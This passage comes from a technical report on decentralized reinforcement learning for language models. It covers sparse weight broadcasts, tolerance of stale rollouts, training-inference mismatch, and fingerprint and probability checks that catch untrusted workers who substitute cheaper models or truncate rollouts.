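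Whether AuroraRL's workers end up with exactly the right weights is disputed. AuroraRL sends the difference between each weight's old and new values, which the worker adds to its copy, while PULSESync sends the new value itself. Jiang and colleagues point out that addition can introduce rounding errors, which carry over into later versions. They are right in principle, but it should seldom matter. When two BF16 numbers have the same sign and neither is more than twice the other, their difference is also an exact BF16 number, so the addition gives the right answer. Errors can arise only when a weight more than doubles, more than halves or changes sign in one update, which only very small weights are likely to do. Overwriting the old value avoids these errors and uses about the same bandwidth.

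### Training an adapter instead

The trainer can also shrink the broadcast by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Workers download the model once, and after that they need only the latest adapter.

For a square table of weights with *d* rows and columns, an adapter of rank *r* adds two thin tables with *dr* weights each. Its size relative to the original is therefore

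$$\frac{2dr}{d^2} = \frac{2r}{d}$$

With *d* = 5,120 and *r* = 32, the adapter is 1.25% as large as the weight matrix it modifies. Nearly all of an adapter's weights change at every update, so Hu and colleagues send adapters whole and use their sparse method only for other weights. A complete adapter needs no list of positions, so the traffic is similar to that of a sparse update that changes 1% of the weights and is about 1.6% of the size of the full model.

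Adapters are more convenient when workers come and go. A worker that misses ten updates needs only the newest adapter, whereas with PULSESync it needs all ten sets of changes. An adapter's size also doesn't depend on the learning rate or on rounding. But adapters, unlike sparse updates, restrict what the model can learn, because each table can change only in ways that two thin tables can express.

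### When the savings shrink

Few weights change at each update only because the learning rate is low. Pretraining typically uses rates around 100 times higher, according to *AuroraRL*, and would change many more. Reinforcement learning therefore needs to send less data than pretraining, an advantage it didn't have when the full weights were broadcast. This advantage is likely to last, because developers have reasons besides bandwidth to keep the rate low. In the experiments behind PULSESync, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable.

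The choice of optimizer could also matter, because the explanation relies on Adam keeping each change close to the learning rate. PULSESync's developers warn that it may not hold for alternatives such as Muon. Going by Hu and colleagues' measurements, a run that generated rollouts in FP16 would have to send about four times as many changes as one in BF16, while a run in FP8 would have to send about a tenth as many.

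New workers still need the full weights. grail publishes a complete copy every 50 rounds, and a new worker downloads the latest copy and all the changes since. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the copy is 14 GB and the changes are up to 5.3 GB. This download takes a small share of the time of a worker that stays for days, but a worker that is available only for an hour in the evening may spend much of that hour downloading. For a 32-billion-parameter model on a 100 Mb/s connection, the first download takes 83 minutes.

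Workers also have to apply the changes in order, because each set of changes fits only the version of the weights the trainer computed it against. An interruption partway through can leave a worker with a mixture of old and new weights. The worker can detect this with checksums and version numbers, but it then has to repeat the transfer or start from a full copy.

### Trillion-parameter models and Composer 2

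For the largest models, sending full weights is slow even between commercial data centers. Jiang and colleagues took 87.5 minutes to transfer a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions. Their system, which sends only the changes, was 12 to 40 times faster across models from 30 billion to a trillion parameters. They tested it with 3% and 5% of the weights changing, which is more than they had observed in practice. They estimate that a complete training step for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 would be only 1.4 to 1.5 times faster, because the rest of the step is no faster.

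Hu and colleagues tested a 106-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs. With the cluster's fastest networking switched off, their method cut broadcast time from 45.6 seconds to 2.3. They projected the times for a 671-billion-parameter model from that result. The slower network still carried about 180 Gb/s per machine, some 300 times SHARDCAST's average, so these tests confirm that the changes are sparse at large scale but don't show that a broadcast over the internet would be practical. At 3.2 bytes per change, updating 1% of a trillion-parameter model would require sending about 32 GB, roughly half of what each INTELLECT-2 worker downloaded per step. This would take about 7 minutes at SHARDCAST's average speed.

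Most models of this size use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Hu and colleagues found that 98% of the expert weight tables in their 30-billion-parameter model changed at every one of ten consecutive steps. A large batch contains enough different tokens to reach almost every expert. This is evidence against the AuroraRL developers' expectation that a mixture of experts would make updates even sparser by limiting changes to the experts that the tokens had used.

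Cursor's Composer 2 is the clearest example of such a model trained over long distances. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, its base model, Kimi K2.5, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. In BF16, one copy would take up about 2 terabytes and take almost eight hours to send at SHARDCAST's average speed. Cursor therefore put only compressed differences between versions in the shared cloud storage, and the rollout clusters rebuilt the weights from them. The run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. According to *AuroraRL*, it was spread out because no single region had the capacity for the trainer, the rollout GPUs and hundreds of thousands of coding environments.

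Fireworks says it reused capacity from its regular inference service for the rollouts. This is plausible because its clusters needed no direct link to the trainer. However, those clusters had far better network connections than most volunteers have.

Composer 2's rollouts are larger because they also include which experts the worker used for each token. The trainer uses the same experts, because a different choice would change the token's probability. In a model that picks 8 experts in each of 60 expert layers, this adds 480 numbers per token, or nearly a kilobyte at 2 bytes each. For a batch the size of INTELLECT-2's, the rollouts would grow from 0.4 GB to more than 30 GB before compression. That is still manageable when shared among hundreds of workers, but they have to upload it, and home connections usually upload more slowly than they download.

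### The trainer still needs fast links

Sparse updates don't reduce the traffic between GPUs inside the trainer. Those GPUs have to exchange gradients, and about 99% of the values in a gradient are nonzero. The updates become sparse only after the optimizer has turned the gradient into new weights, when rounding hides most of the changes. INTELLECT-2 and AuroraRL avoid the problem by keeping the trainer in one place.

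*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* also proposes PULSELoCo, a way to split the trainer that builds on DiLoCo. Several trainers start from the same weights, and each makes up to eight updates on its own. Each then calculates how far its weights have moved and sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 value. It saves the smaller changes and adds them to its next total, so they are sent once they have built up enough. The trainers average the changes, apply the result and start the next round with identical weights.

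In tests with four trainers on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, PULSELoCo ended with about the same math accuracy as DiLoCo, although it sometimes learned more slowly at first. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each trainer sent 1.77 GB per round instead of DiLoCo's 30.5 GB. Exchanging full gradients at each of the round's eight updates would have taken about 244 GB.

These figures are the sizes of the data, because the four trainers were GPUs in one machine with very fast internal links. The experiments show that training tolerates this kind of communication, but they did not test it over a real network. The developers calculate that keeping the GPUs busy 90% of the time would require about 2.6 Gb/s for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.2 Gb/s for sending weights to rollout workers. Both estimates assume 50 seconds of computing between transfers, with no overlap between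 computing and transfer.

Splitting the trainer is also harder in reinforcement learning than in pretraining in one respect, because the rollouts become outdated between exchanges. In pretraining, the text stays the same however far the trainers drift apart, and DiLoCo often runs for much longer between exchanges. In PULSELoCo, the rollouts come from the last weights that all the trainers shared, so they represent each trainer's current model less and less well as it makes its own updates. The main comparison used at most eight updates between exchanges for the Qwen models, and the Llama model became unstable with more than four.

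## How stale a rollout can be and still teach

A worker that keeps generating rollouts while new weights download is running an out-of-date policy. A rollout's policy lag is the number of updates between the weights that generated it and the weights it trains. The third premise depends on how well a policy learns from old rollouts.

The approach is older than decentralized training. In earlier forms of reinforcement learning, IMPALA (2018) separated the machines that acted from the machine that learned. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch et al., 2024) brought the idea to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

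### Three schedules

The table assumes that generating a batch of rollouts takes one period and training on it takes another. It tracks version 10 of the weights once the trainer finishes it. The first two schedules assume links fast enough to deliver the weights almost at once, but in the last the download takes a full period.

| Period | Synchronous | One step behind | Two steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
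| 1 | Workers write with version 10; trainer waits | Workers write with version 10; trainer makes version 11 | Workers download version 10 while writing with version 9; trainer makes version 11 |
| 2 | Trainer uses version 10's rollouts to make version 11; workers wait | Trainer uses version 10's rollouts to turn version 11 into 12 | Workers write with version 10; trainer makes version 12 |
| 3 | Workers write with version 11; trainer waits | Trainer uses version 11's rollouts to turn version 12 into 13 | Trainer uses version 10's rollouts to turn version 12 into 13 |
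| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 |

INTELLECT-2 trained on rollouts that were two steps old. Each step contained eight updates, so the rollouts were 16 updates old when the trainer started on a batch and 23 updates old by the end. Other teams measure lag in single updates, so a lag of four in one paper can be a much bigger gap than in another.

How much a stale rollout can teach depends on how far the policy has moved since the rollout was generated, but workers also need enough time to transfer data and generate rollouts. At the same lag in steps, a run with longer steps gives workers more time, so it can use slower connections. INTELLECT-2's two-step lag gave workers about 44 minutes. The grail platform works in six-minute rounds and trains on rollouts about one round old.

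### The importance ratio

A batch of old rollouts over-represents what the old policy preferred. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each token by its importance ratio *r*, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If a token's probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.03, the current policy would write it 1.5 times as often at that point, so the trainer gives it a weight of 1.5.

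Large ratios are dangerous because a few rare tokens can dominate an update. GRPO therefore clips the ratio to a narrow range, which for INTELLECT-2 was 0.8 to 1.2. It multiplies both the original ratio and the clipped one by the advantage *A*, and uses whichever result is smaller:

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

If the token came from a successful rollout with an advantage of +1, the two results are 1.5 and 1.2, and GRPO uses 1.2. That value doesn't depend on the token's current probability, so the token has no effect on the gradient. This batch therefore stops raising the token's probability once it has gone from 0.02 to 0.024.

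With an advantage of −1, the results are −1.5 and −1.2. The smaller is −1.5, so the clip has no effect. This is deliberate, because a token from a failed rollout has become more likely and the trainer should push it back down. But the size of that push has no limit. If the token's probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.5, the ratio would be 500, and that token would count as much as 500 ordinary ones.

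Jaghouar and colleagues identified these unbounded ratios as a major cause of the spikes that made their models collapse, particularly the larger ones. They added a second bound, *δ* = 4, for negative advantages. At a ratio of 1.5, the trainer still lowers the token's probability by the full amount. At a ratio of 500, the bound holds the result at −4, so the token drops out of the gradient, as it does under the ordinary clip. They report that training became much more stable.

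However, neither bound corrected for the two steps of lag between workers and trainer. INTELLECT-2's trainer calculated the "old" probabilities itself, using its weights at the start of each step, so its ratios covered only the changes during that step's eight updates.

### How much lag learning tolerates

Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues repeated an existing synchronous training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token context limit. With lags of up to four steps, the model's reward rose as it had in the synchronous run.

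Templar Research also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with grail's one-round lag, and cites INTELLECT-2's framework as a reason to expect such delays to be safe. It changed GRPO in two ways that help with old rollouts. It used one length-adjusted importance ratio for each rollout, because separate ratios for each token are noisier. It also made the upper clip looser than the lower one, so that good but unlikely tokens could gain probability faster.

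*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) recommends lags of up to eight steps. In the main run in *RLAX* (2025), the trainer accepted rollouts up to 32 steps old. Lowering the limit to 16 increased the average step time from 45 to 75 seconds, because the trainer and workers spent more time waiting for each other. High lag didn't slow learning per step in that run, but it did in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten training samples. *RLAX* concludes that the effect depends on the workload and recommends testing it before each large run.

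*AuroraRL*, by contrast, says that decentralized systems like Prime Intellect's hide their slow broadcasts behind "multi-step staleness that compromises model quality". The claim appears in a comparison of rival designs, without figures. AuroraRL's own weight updates are small enough to keep the lag to one step.

*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that stale rollouts can hurt training. It compares synchronous GRPO with ordinary asynchronous GRPO and several methods meant to fix the asynchronous version. In one test, a 30-billion-parameter model learned to search documents for obscure answers, using rollouts about six versions old in the asynchronous runs. It scored 38.6% after synchronous training and 28.9% after ordinary asynchronous training. On grade-school math with tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 96.1% to 60.7%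 when rollouts were about 18 versions old.

By contrast, *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that standard GRPO on math problems stayed within about 5% of synchronous training at lags of up to six, but diverged at 11. The tests used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

INTELLECT-2's small test therefore doesn't settle the question. In the team's stability experiments, the smaller models stayed stable, while both 32-billion-parameter models became less stable as training went on. Rewards rose in the full 32-billion-parameter run, so the model did learn at a lag of two steps. But the team had compared lagged with synchronous training only at 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much lag hurts learning at the larger size. The test also used short rollouts, which give the old and new policies fewer tokens over which to diverge.

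AuroraRL's criticism holds for uncorrected GRPO on some tasks, but not in general. Several steps of lag did almost no harm on single-answer math but considerable harm on long tasks with tools, which frontier developers increasingly train on.

The learning rate matters too, because old rollouts are less outdated when each update changes the policy less. Song and colleagues cite an analysis in which the highest stable learning rate falls roughly in proportion to the lag. If so, lag multiplied by learning rate is a fairer way to compare runs than lag alone. By that measure, INTELLECT-2 was less extreme than it looks from lag alone, since its 16 to 23 updates at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ are equivalent to about five to seven updates at 10⁻⁶.

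### Rollouts that outlive several updates

Rollouts can become stale even without network delay, because some take longer to generate than the trainer takes to update the policy. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median, both on public math problems and in production at the Chinese company Meituan. On agent tasks, a rollout can last for hours. A three-hour rollout would span about eight of INTELLECT-2's 22-minute steps.

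If every node waits for the slowest rollout, most of the chips sit idle. Discarding unfinished rollouts avoids that, but it disproportionately removes long ones, which often contain the reasoning that hard problems need. A fixed lag limit has the same bias, and the bias is worse on a network of volunteers, where slow hardware delays long rollouts even more.

Many systems, including Reflection's for Beam, instead switch to the new weights partway through a rollout. This requires extra reprocessing of the text generated so far, and the finished rollout contains tokens from several policies. Zhao and colleagues found that the new weights produce less certain predictions when continuing text generated by other weights, so importance ratios jump at each switch.

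DORA keeps several versions of the policy running at once. Each rollout finishes under the version that started it, while new rollouts start with the latest version. The system limits the number of versions and drops the oldest only when all its rollouts are done. As those rollouts finish, DORA moves the remaining ones onto fewer machines and gives the freed machines to newer versions.

With a 32-billion-parameter model and a lag limit of three, DORA's rewards closely followed those of synchronous training over 100 steps. Switching weights mid-rollout under the same limit gave lower rewards late in training. On 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as the synchronous system. Meituan has used it on 4,096 accelerators to train a model with about 500 billion parameters.

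This is the best direct evidence that a modest lag is harmless at 32 billion parameters, although 100 steps is a short test. The test ran in a data center, where DORA can move a rollout and tens of gigabytes of stored state between machines. A decentralized system could still adopt the simplest part of the design, which is to let each worker finish its current rollout before loading new weights.

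### When worker and trainer disagree

Rollouts can be off-policy even with no lag, because the worker and the trainer run the same weights through different software. The worker's software is built to generate tokens quickly, while the trainer's is built to compute gradients, and the two may use different number formats or contain different bugs. Even identical formulas can give different results, because rounding makes the order of addition matter. In a 4-bit format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2 (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*). A worker generates one token at a time while a trainer processes many in parallel, so they often add numbers in different orders.

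The resulting gap is called training-inference mismatch. It is hard to avoid when contributors use many kinds of GPU, and the same noise complicates inference proofs. INTELLECT-2 had the trainer recalculate token probabilities, but this doesn't remove the mismatch, because the trainer's probability for a token may differ from the one the worker used.

A small mismatch can do lasting damage if it always favors the same token. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, but a worker with the same weights writes the first one 52% of the time. Every rollout earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The updates toward the two tokens would cancel out if the worker wrote them equally often, but the first token gets slightly more, so the trainer's probability for it moves toward 52%. The trainer then sends the new weights to the worker, whose software adds the same bias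 again, and the worker now writes the first token about 54% of the time.

Marek and Ryabinin call this feedback loop "drift" and argue that it is the main reason mismatch makes training unstable. Comparing rollouts within a group, as GRPO does, reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, because advantages sum to zero across the group but not at each point within a rollout. When a rollout starts well, most continuations from that point succeed and their average advantage is positive, so the trainer still moves toward the worker's bias.

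The proposed remedy, score centering, calculates the average push that the worker's probabilities would produce at each position and subtracts it. In the example, this cancels the extra pushes toward the first token. Importance ratios can also cancel drift, but they become very large for rare tokens, and clipping them brings some of the drift back.

To create a severe mismatch, Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model on INTELLECT-2's math problems while the worker ran a coarsely rounded version of it. With mild rounding, training was stable for 800 steps without any correction. The coarser the rounding, the more score centering outperformed the methods based on importance ratios. These results suggest that ordinary numerical differences are often tolerable, at least over a few hundred steps, and that the correction matters most when workers compress the model to fit on cheap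 hardware.

Other fixes change the computation itself. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) lists two. One is to use software that gives the same result regardless of how many texts it processes together, though Marek and Ryabinin warn that such software uses GPUs less efficiently. The other is to use FP16, which rounds more finely than BF16, for both training and generation. This reduces the mismatch without eliminating it, and FP16 covers a narrower range of values.

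Score centering requires the worker to report its probabilities for many possible next tokens, not only the one it chose. This extra data matters more over the internet than in a data center. Marek and Ryabinin recorded the top 128 and found that 32 worked equally well. At 6 bytes per entry, 128 entries add 768 bytes to each token. For a batch the size of INTELLECT-2's, that adds about 25 GB, compared with 0.4 GB for the rollouts and proofs alone. With 32 entries, it adds about 6 GB.

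Lambert lists Tinker's StableReinforce and the model Ripple-65B as industry uses of score centering. But the method can fail when lag is severe. *Sampler Replay* (2026) describes tests in which workers received new weights only every 64 updates, so rollouts were up to 63 updates old. On a number puzzle, score centering failed alone but worked with capped importance ratios. On grade-school math, even the combination failed, although a rival method succeeded. The experimenters note that the capped ratios also shrink each update, so part of their benefit may come from slower learning.

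### Deciding which old data to trust

A common way to handle lag is to discard tokens whose importance ratios are too far from 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that using the same limit for every token removes the wrong ones. Probabilities naturally change a lot between versions when the policy spreads them over many possible next tokens, and those tokens may be useful exploration. A large ratio is more likely to be noise when one token has nearly all the probability. For example, if the worker gives an unlikely token a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer gives it 0.0003, the ratio is 3, although the difference is negligible.

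Their method, an entropy-normalized trust region, adjusts the limit to the policy's uncertainty, measured by its entropy *H*. It keeps a token only if

$$\frac{(\ln r)^2}{H + \epsilon} \le \tau$$

where *τ* is the limit and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the token that went from 0.02 to 0.03, (ln 1.5)² is about 0.16. If the entropy is 2, which means many continuations are plausible, the score is about 0.08. If the entropy is 0.1, so that one other token is almost certain, the score is about 1.6. The same change is 20 times as suspicious in the second case.

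On the document search task, this recovered most of what asynchronous training had lost, scoring 37.3% compared with 38.6% for synchronous training. On competition math, where ordinary asynchronous GRPO collapsed, it averaged 17.0% compared with 17.5%, and each training step took 515 seconds instead of 1,356. Training remained stable when rollouts were 30 versions old, but the reward fell steadily as the lag increased.

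*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters whole rollouts instead of individual tokens. An importance ratio corrects for how often the current policy would choose a token in a given context, but the old policy generated that context, and the current one might never have reached it. Discarding a single token also leaves in place the later tokens that depended on it. FlashREINFORCE therefore averages how far the policy's probabilities have moved across the rollout and discards the entire rollout if the average is too high.

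It also generates only one rollout per prompt and compares each reward with the batch average, so a finished rollout never waits for the rest of its group. This suits workers of different speeds and would also remove the need to discard groups with identical rewards.

FlashREINFORCE trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates with a lag of about four updates, raising its average accuracy on two years of AIME problems from 21.7% to 33.7%. Without the check on whole rollouts, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates and ended at 30.6%. In another experiment, which applied the check to individual tokens instead, training worked for over a thousand updates and then collapsed. Short tests, including most of those described above, could easily miss failures like these.

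A 30-billion-parameter model also trained stably for 1,450 updates at a lag of about eight. It scored 67.1% on three math tests after 800 updates, compared with 60.3% for ordinary GRPO at a lag of one. The two runs differed in much more than lag, so lag may still hurt training, but a good method can more than make up for it.

### How many workers keep a trainer busy

*StaleFlow* (2026) sorts systems into those that allow one step of lag, those with no limit, and those that let the user choose a limit, and favors the last kind. In ECHO-2, which is of that kind, the user sets a staleness budget *S*, the maximum lag allowed, and the trainer discards rollouts that exceed it. By default, ECHO-2 broadcasts new weights every *S* − 1 updates.

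The budget determines how many workers the run needs. Let *κ* be the number of updates between broadcasts, *T* the time per update, *B* the time for a broadcast and *R* the number of rollouts per update. Between broadcasts, the workers have *κT* seconds to receive the new weights and write *κR* rollouts. To keep the trainer busy, they must together produce at least

$$\frac{\kappa R}{\kappa T - B}$$

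rollouts per second. A larger budget spreads the cost of each broadcast over more updates, so fewer workers are enough.

In one of Song and colleagues' tests, a broadcast took about 1,440 seconds, and an update of their 8-billion-parameter model took roughly 1,600. The table uses those times and assumes 2,000 rollouts per update. Its last column replaces the full broadcast with a 202 MB sparse update, the size AuroraRL achieved for a model that large. Sending it takes 16 seconds at the same 100 Mb/s per worker.

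| Staleness budget | Updates between broadcasts | Rollouts per second needed, full weights | Rollouts per second needed, sparse update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.27 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

Raising the budget from 3 to 6 cuts the number of workers needed by a third. Sending only the changed weights cuts that number by almost half without adding any lag. Real sparse updates would be somewhat larger, since each covers several training updates, but this hardly affects the result. ECHO-2 doesn't yet send sparse updates, though its developers plan to. Once broadcasts are that small, the network gives little reason to accept a lag of more than a step or two, and long rollouts become the main cause of lag.

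Song and colleagues measured the savings by renting consumer RTX 5090 cards at $0.35 an hour for the rollouts and using data-center A100s at $3.06 an hour for the training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reaching a given accuracy cost 33% to 36% less than with A100s alone. The only check on the rollouts was that the data had the right format, so the savings don't include the cost of verifying work from untrusted nodes.

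ECHO-2's advantage was much smaller in a comparison with Prime Intellect's own software on a 32-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect's system generated rollouts on ten H100s over a fast local network, while ECHO-2 used 76 RTX 5090s over a wide-area network. Running 100 steps cost $1,826 with ECHO-2 and $1,914 with Prime Intellect's system, a saving of 4.6%. At the rental prices used in the comparison, the 76 RTX 5090s cost $26.60 an hour and the ten H100s cost $29. The saving would disappear if the price of an RTX 5090 rose from 35 cents an hour to just over 38.

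## Checking that a worker ran the right model

An organizer that pays untrusted workers for rollouts also has to pay to check them, because a worker can save money by running a smaller model whose rollouts can look much the same.

For each rollout, the organizer needs to know that the worker sampled the submitted tokens from the assigned version of the policy, using the assigned prompt and settings. The settings include the number format and the temperature, which controls how often the worker picks a less likely token. A worker might violate any of these requirements deliberately to save money, or accidentally because of a software bug.

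### Why checking costs less than generating

A validator already has the rollout's text, so it can run all the tokens through the policy in one parallel pass, known as prefill, instead of generating them again. This takes the same 2*N* FLOP per token as decoding but uses the chip far more efficiently. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that prefill has three to five times the throughput of decoding, while Jaghouar and colleagues say that a validator can work up to 100 times faster than the worker. The speedup probably depends on how many rollouts the worker generates at once, since decoding in larger batches wastes less of the chip's capacity.

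The lower figure is safer for planning. If checking has three to five times the throughput of generation, checking all rollouts would take 20% to 33% of the GPU-hours needed to generate them, and checking one in ten would take 2% to 3%.

### Why exact comparison fails

The simplest check, rerunning the computation and comparing the results bit by bit, fails because of the same rounding differences that cause training-inference mismatch. Even a single system's results can vary, because the order of its additions often depends on how many texts it is processing at once. A tiny difference that changes one token can change every token after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and gave 80 different answers.

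A validator avoids that problem by reading the worker's tokens instead of choosing its own. Rounding will still make its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, differ slightly from the worker's. The validator therefore needs a fingerprint of the activations that matches despite rounding differences but not if the worker ran a different model.

### TOPLOC

INTELLECT-2 used a fingerprint that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, had developed at Prime Intellect. It works as follows:

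1. While writing, the worker saves the activations of the model's final hidden layer. From every 32 tokens' worth, it picks the 128 largest, which rounding is least likely to reorder.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, a curve that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, and with 2 more bytes for decoding the positions, the proof takes 258 bytes.
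3. The validator reads the finished text with its own copy of the policy and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. It evaluates the worker's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values. It rejects the rollout if too many differ in rough size, or if the remaining digits are too far apart on average.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, storing all the activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes, roughly 1,000 times as much as storing a proof. In INTELLECT-2, the worker's CPU built the proofs while its GPU kept generating, so building them reduced throughput by only about 1%.

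Ong and colleagues reported that in their tests TOPLOC passed every honest run, including runs on different GPUs, and caught every change of model, prompt or number format. However, Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC fails to detect small deviations such as quantization (storing a model's numbers in fewer bits), because it applies one fixed threshold to every model. Ong and colleagues themselves found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model.

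TOPLOC's weakness seems to lie more in its threshold than in its fingerprints. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the fingerprints for each model, it recognized 4-bit versions almost perfectly from a few tokens. An organizer that trains one known policy can calibrate its thresholds in the same way.

Mixed hardware is a more serious problem for a volunteer network. In one test, a cheating worker ran the right 30-billion-parameter model but stored its record of earlier tokens in an 8-bit format. To catch this reliably within 32 tokens, TOPLOC needed about 0.6 bytes per token when the worker and validator both used H200 GPUs, but 32 bytes per token when the worker used an A100. INTELLECT-2's proofs used about 8 bytes per token. Averaging over the hundreds of 32-token stretches in a long rollout should make up for much of this shortfall.

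Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, needed about 7 bytes in the mixed case. It compresses all the activations, not just the largest, into a few numbers using a random projection, which is a fixed set of random weighted sums. The worker and validator derive the same projection from a shared seed and measure the distance between their results.

Neither fingerprint is likely to show which version of the policy a worker used. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is hard to detect, and consecutive policy versions differ by very slight fine-tuning. A worker could probably skip an occasional download and still pass. The trainer would then receive rollouts from a slightly older policy than recorded, which usually does little harm. A worker that stopped updating altogether should eventually fail, because its policy would differ too much from the current one.

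### The grail proof

The grail platform uses a smaller fingerprint, 4 bytes for each token the validator chooses to check. Templar Research describes three steps. The worker first picks the 32 activations with the largest absolute values. It then sorts each into one of 16 buckets for positive values or 16 for negative ones, with narrow buckets for small values and wide ones for large values. A few activations in any language model are enormous, and buckets of equal width would have to be either too coarse for the rest or too sensitive to rounding in the largest. Finally, the worker multiplies each bucket number *b* by a random coefficient *r* and adds up the results:

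$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i b_i$$

The validator computes the same sum from its own activations and accepts the worker's sum if the two are close enough. The tolerance is 50 for early tokens and increases for later ones, because small numerical differences accumulate over the rollout.

Templar Research estimates how hard this is to forge. Bucket numbers run from −15 to 15 and coefficients from −127 to 127, so the sum can be at most 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960 in either direction. That makes 121,921 possible values. With a tolerance of 100, the validator accepts 201 of them, so a random guess succeeds about 0.16% of the time. The validator checks 16 positions, and the chance of guessing them all is

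$$\left(\frac{201}{121{,}921}\right)^{16} \approx 2^{-148}$$

or about 148 bits of security, above the 128 bits that cryptographers commonly require.

Templar Research's estimate treats all 121,921 values as equally likely, but sums of random positive and negative terms cluster around zero. Even if all 32 activations fell in the outermost buckets, which spreads the sums as widely as possible, a worker that always answered zero would be right about 1.3% of the time. That reduces the security to roughly 100 bits, or less when the bucket numbers are smaller, but guessing is still hopeless.

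More importantly, the calculation covers only blind guessing. A cheater would more likely run a model similar to the policy. Suppose that model put one of the 32 activations into a neighboring bucket at every position and matched the policy on the rest. Each sum would be off by one coefficient, which is within the tolerance of 100 about 79% of the time, so the worker would pass all 16 checks about 2% of the time. With two activations off, it would pass less than 0.1% of the time. The proof is sensitive to small differences, so honest workers must almost never put an activation in the wrong bucket. Templar Research reports essentially no false alarms, and the system bans a worker for about two hours after a single failure. grail also used this proof in the live test with 7-billion-parameter models in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed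 RL*.

### Reading a text is not writing it

Both fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A worker can generate the rollout with a small model, run it through the policy in one parallel pass and submit a valid proof. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a proof as evidence of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

Templar Research saw this cheat early in grail's deployment. It also found workers editing the first few tokens of a rollout to insert hints or the answer. The policy had little left to solve, and rollouts became much shorter.

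Throughput figures from Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a worker can save more than half the compute time by writing the output with a small model and only reading it with the right one. If the small model takes a tenth as much time to run and reading takes a fifth to a third as much time as writing, this cheat takes 30% to 43% as long as honest work. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the worker gains nothing by using a worse model, because it has to run the right model anyway and the forward pass makes up most of the compute time of inference.

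INTELLECT-2 and grail both narrow this gap by checking the probability that the policy assigns to each token in the rollout. The validator gets these probabilities from the same parallel pass, so the check adds little computation. When the policy itself generated the rollout, most tokens have a high probability. A different model often chooses tokens to which the policy assigns a very low probability, which adds a second cluster of probabilities near zero.

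The teams disagree about what text from an honest worker looks like. Jaghouar and colleagues treat two clusters of token probabilities as a sign of cheating, whereas Templar Research says large models often produce two clusters when run honestly. Templar Research cites INTELLECT-2 as having found the same, which appears to be a misreading. Both teams look for an excess of very unlikely tokens. Templar Research tried several statistics and found the 10th percentile of the probabilities most useful, with the median as a backup. grail applies the test to the whole rollout to catch a substituted model, and separately to the opening to catch edits there.

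A worker can also save money by ending rollouts early. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore required each rollout either to reach the maximum length or to finish with the token that marks the end of an answer. The policy had to give that token a probability above 0.1, because otherwise a worker could add it anywhere to cut the rollout short.

Honest workers can fail these checks, because sampling sometimes produces unlikely tokens and some prompts lead to unusual text. grail therefore treats a low 10th percentile as soft evidence and bans a worker only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail in the same round. If 5% of honest rollouts fail independently and the validator samples 20, an honest worker has a 64% chance of at least one failure but almost no chance of ten.

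Probability checks also have a limit that better statistics can't remove, because a small model's text looks less unusual the more closely it imitates the policy. Templar Research lists speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, as a problem it hasn't formally solved. Done properly, speculative decoding leaves the policy's output distribution unchanged because the large model rejects drafted tokens at the correct rate. A dishonest worker could accept too many drafts, and the resulting text would differ only slightly from the policy's own.

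### Fixing the random seed

Sampling is random, so a cheater can pass off an unlikely token as bad luck. Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, removes this excuse by having the worker and validator use the same random numbers.

Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If two candidates score 2.0 and 1.5 and their noise is 0.3 and 1.2, the totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the program picks the second. A validator that knows the seed can recreate the noise and work out which token the program should have picked. Rounding might move the totals by a few hundredths, which could change the choice only when two candidates are nearly tied. The totals here differ by 0.4, so an honest worker would have no reason to submit the first token.

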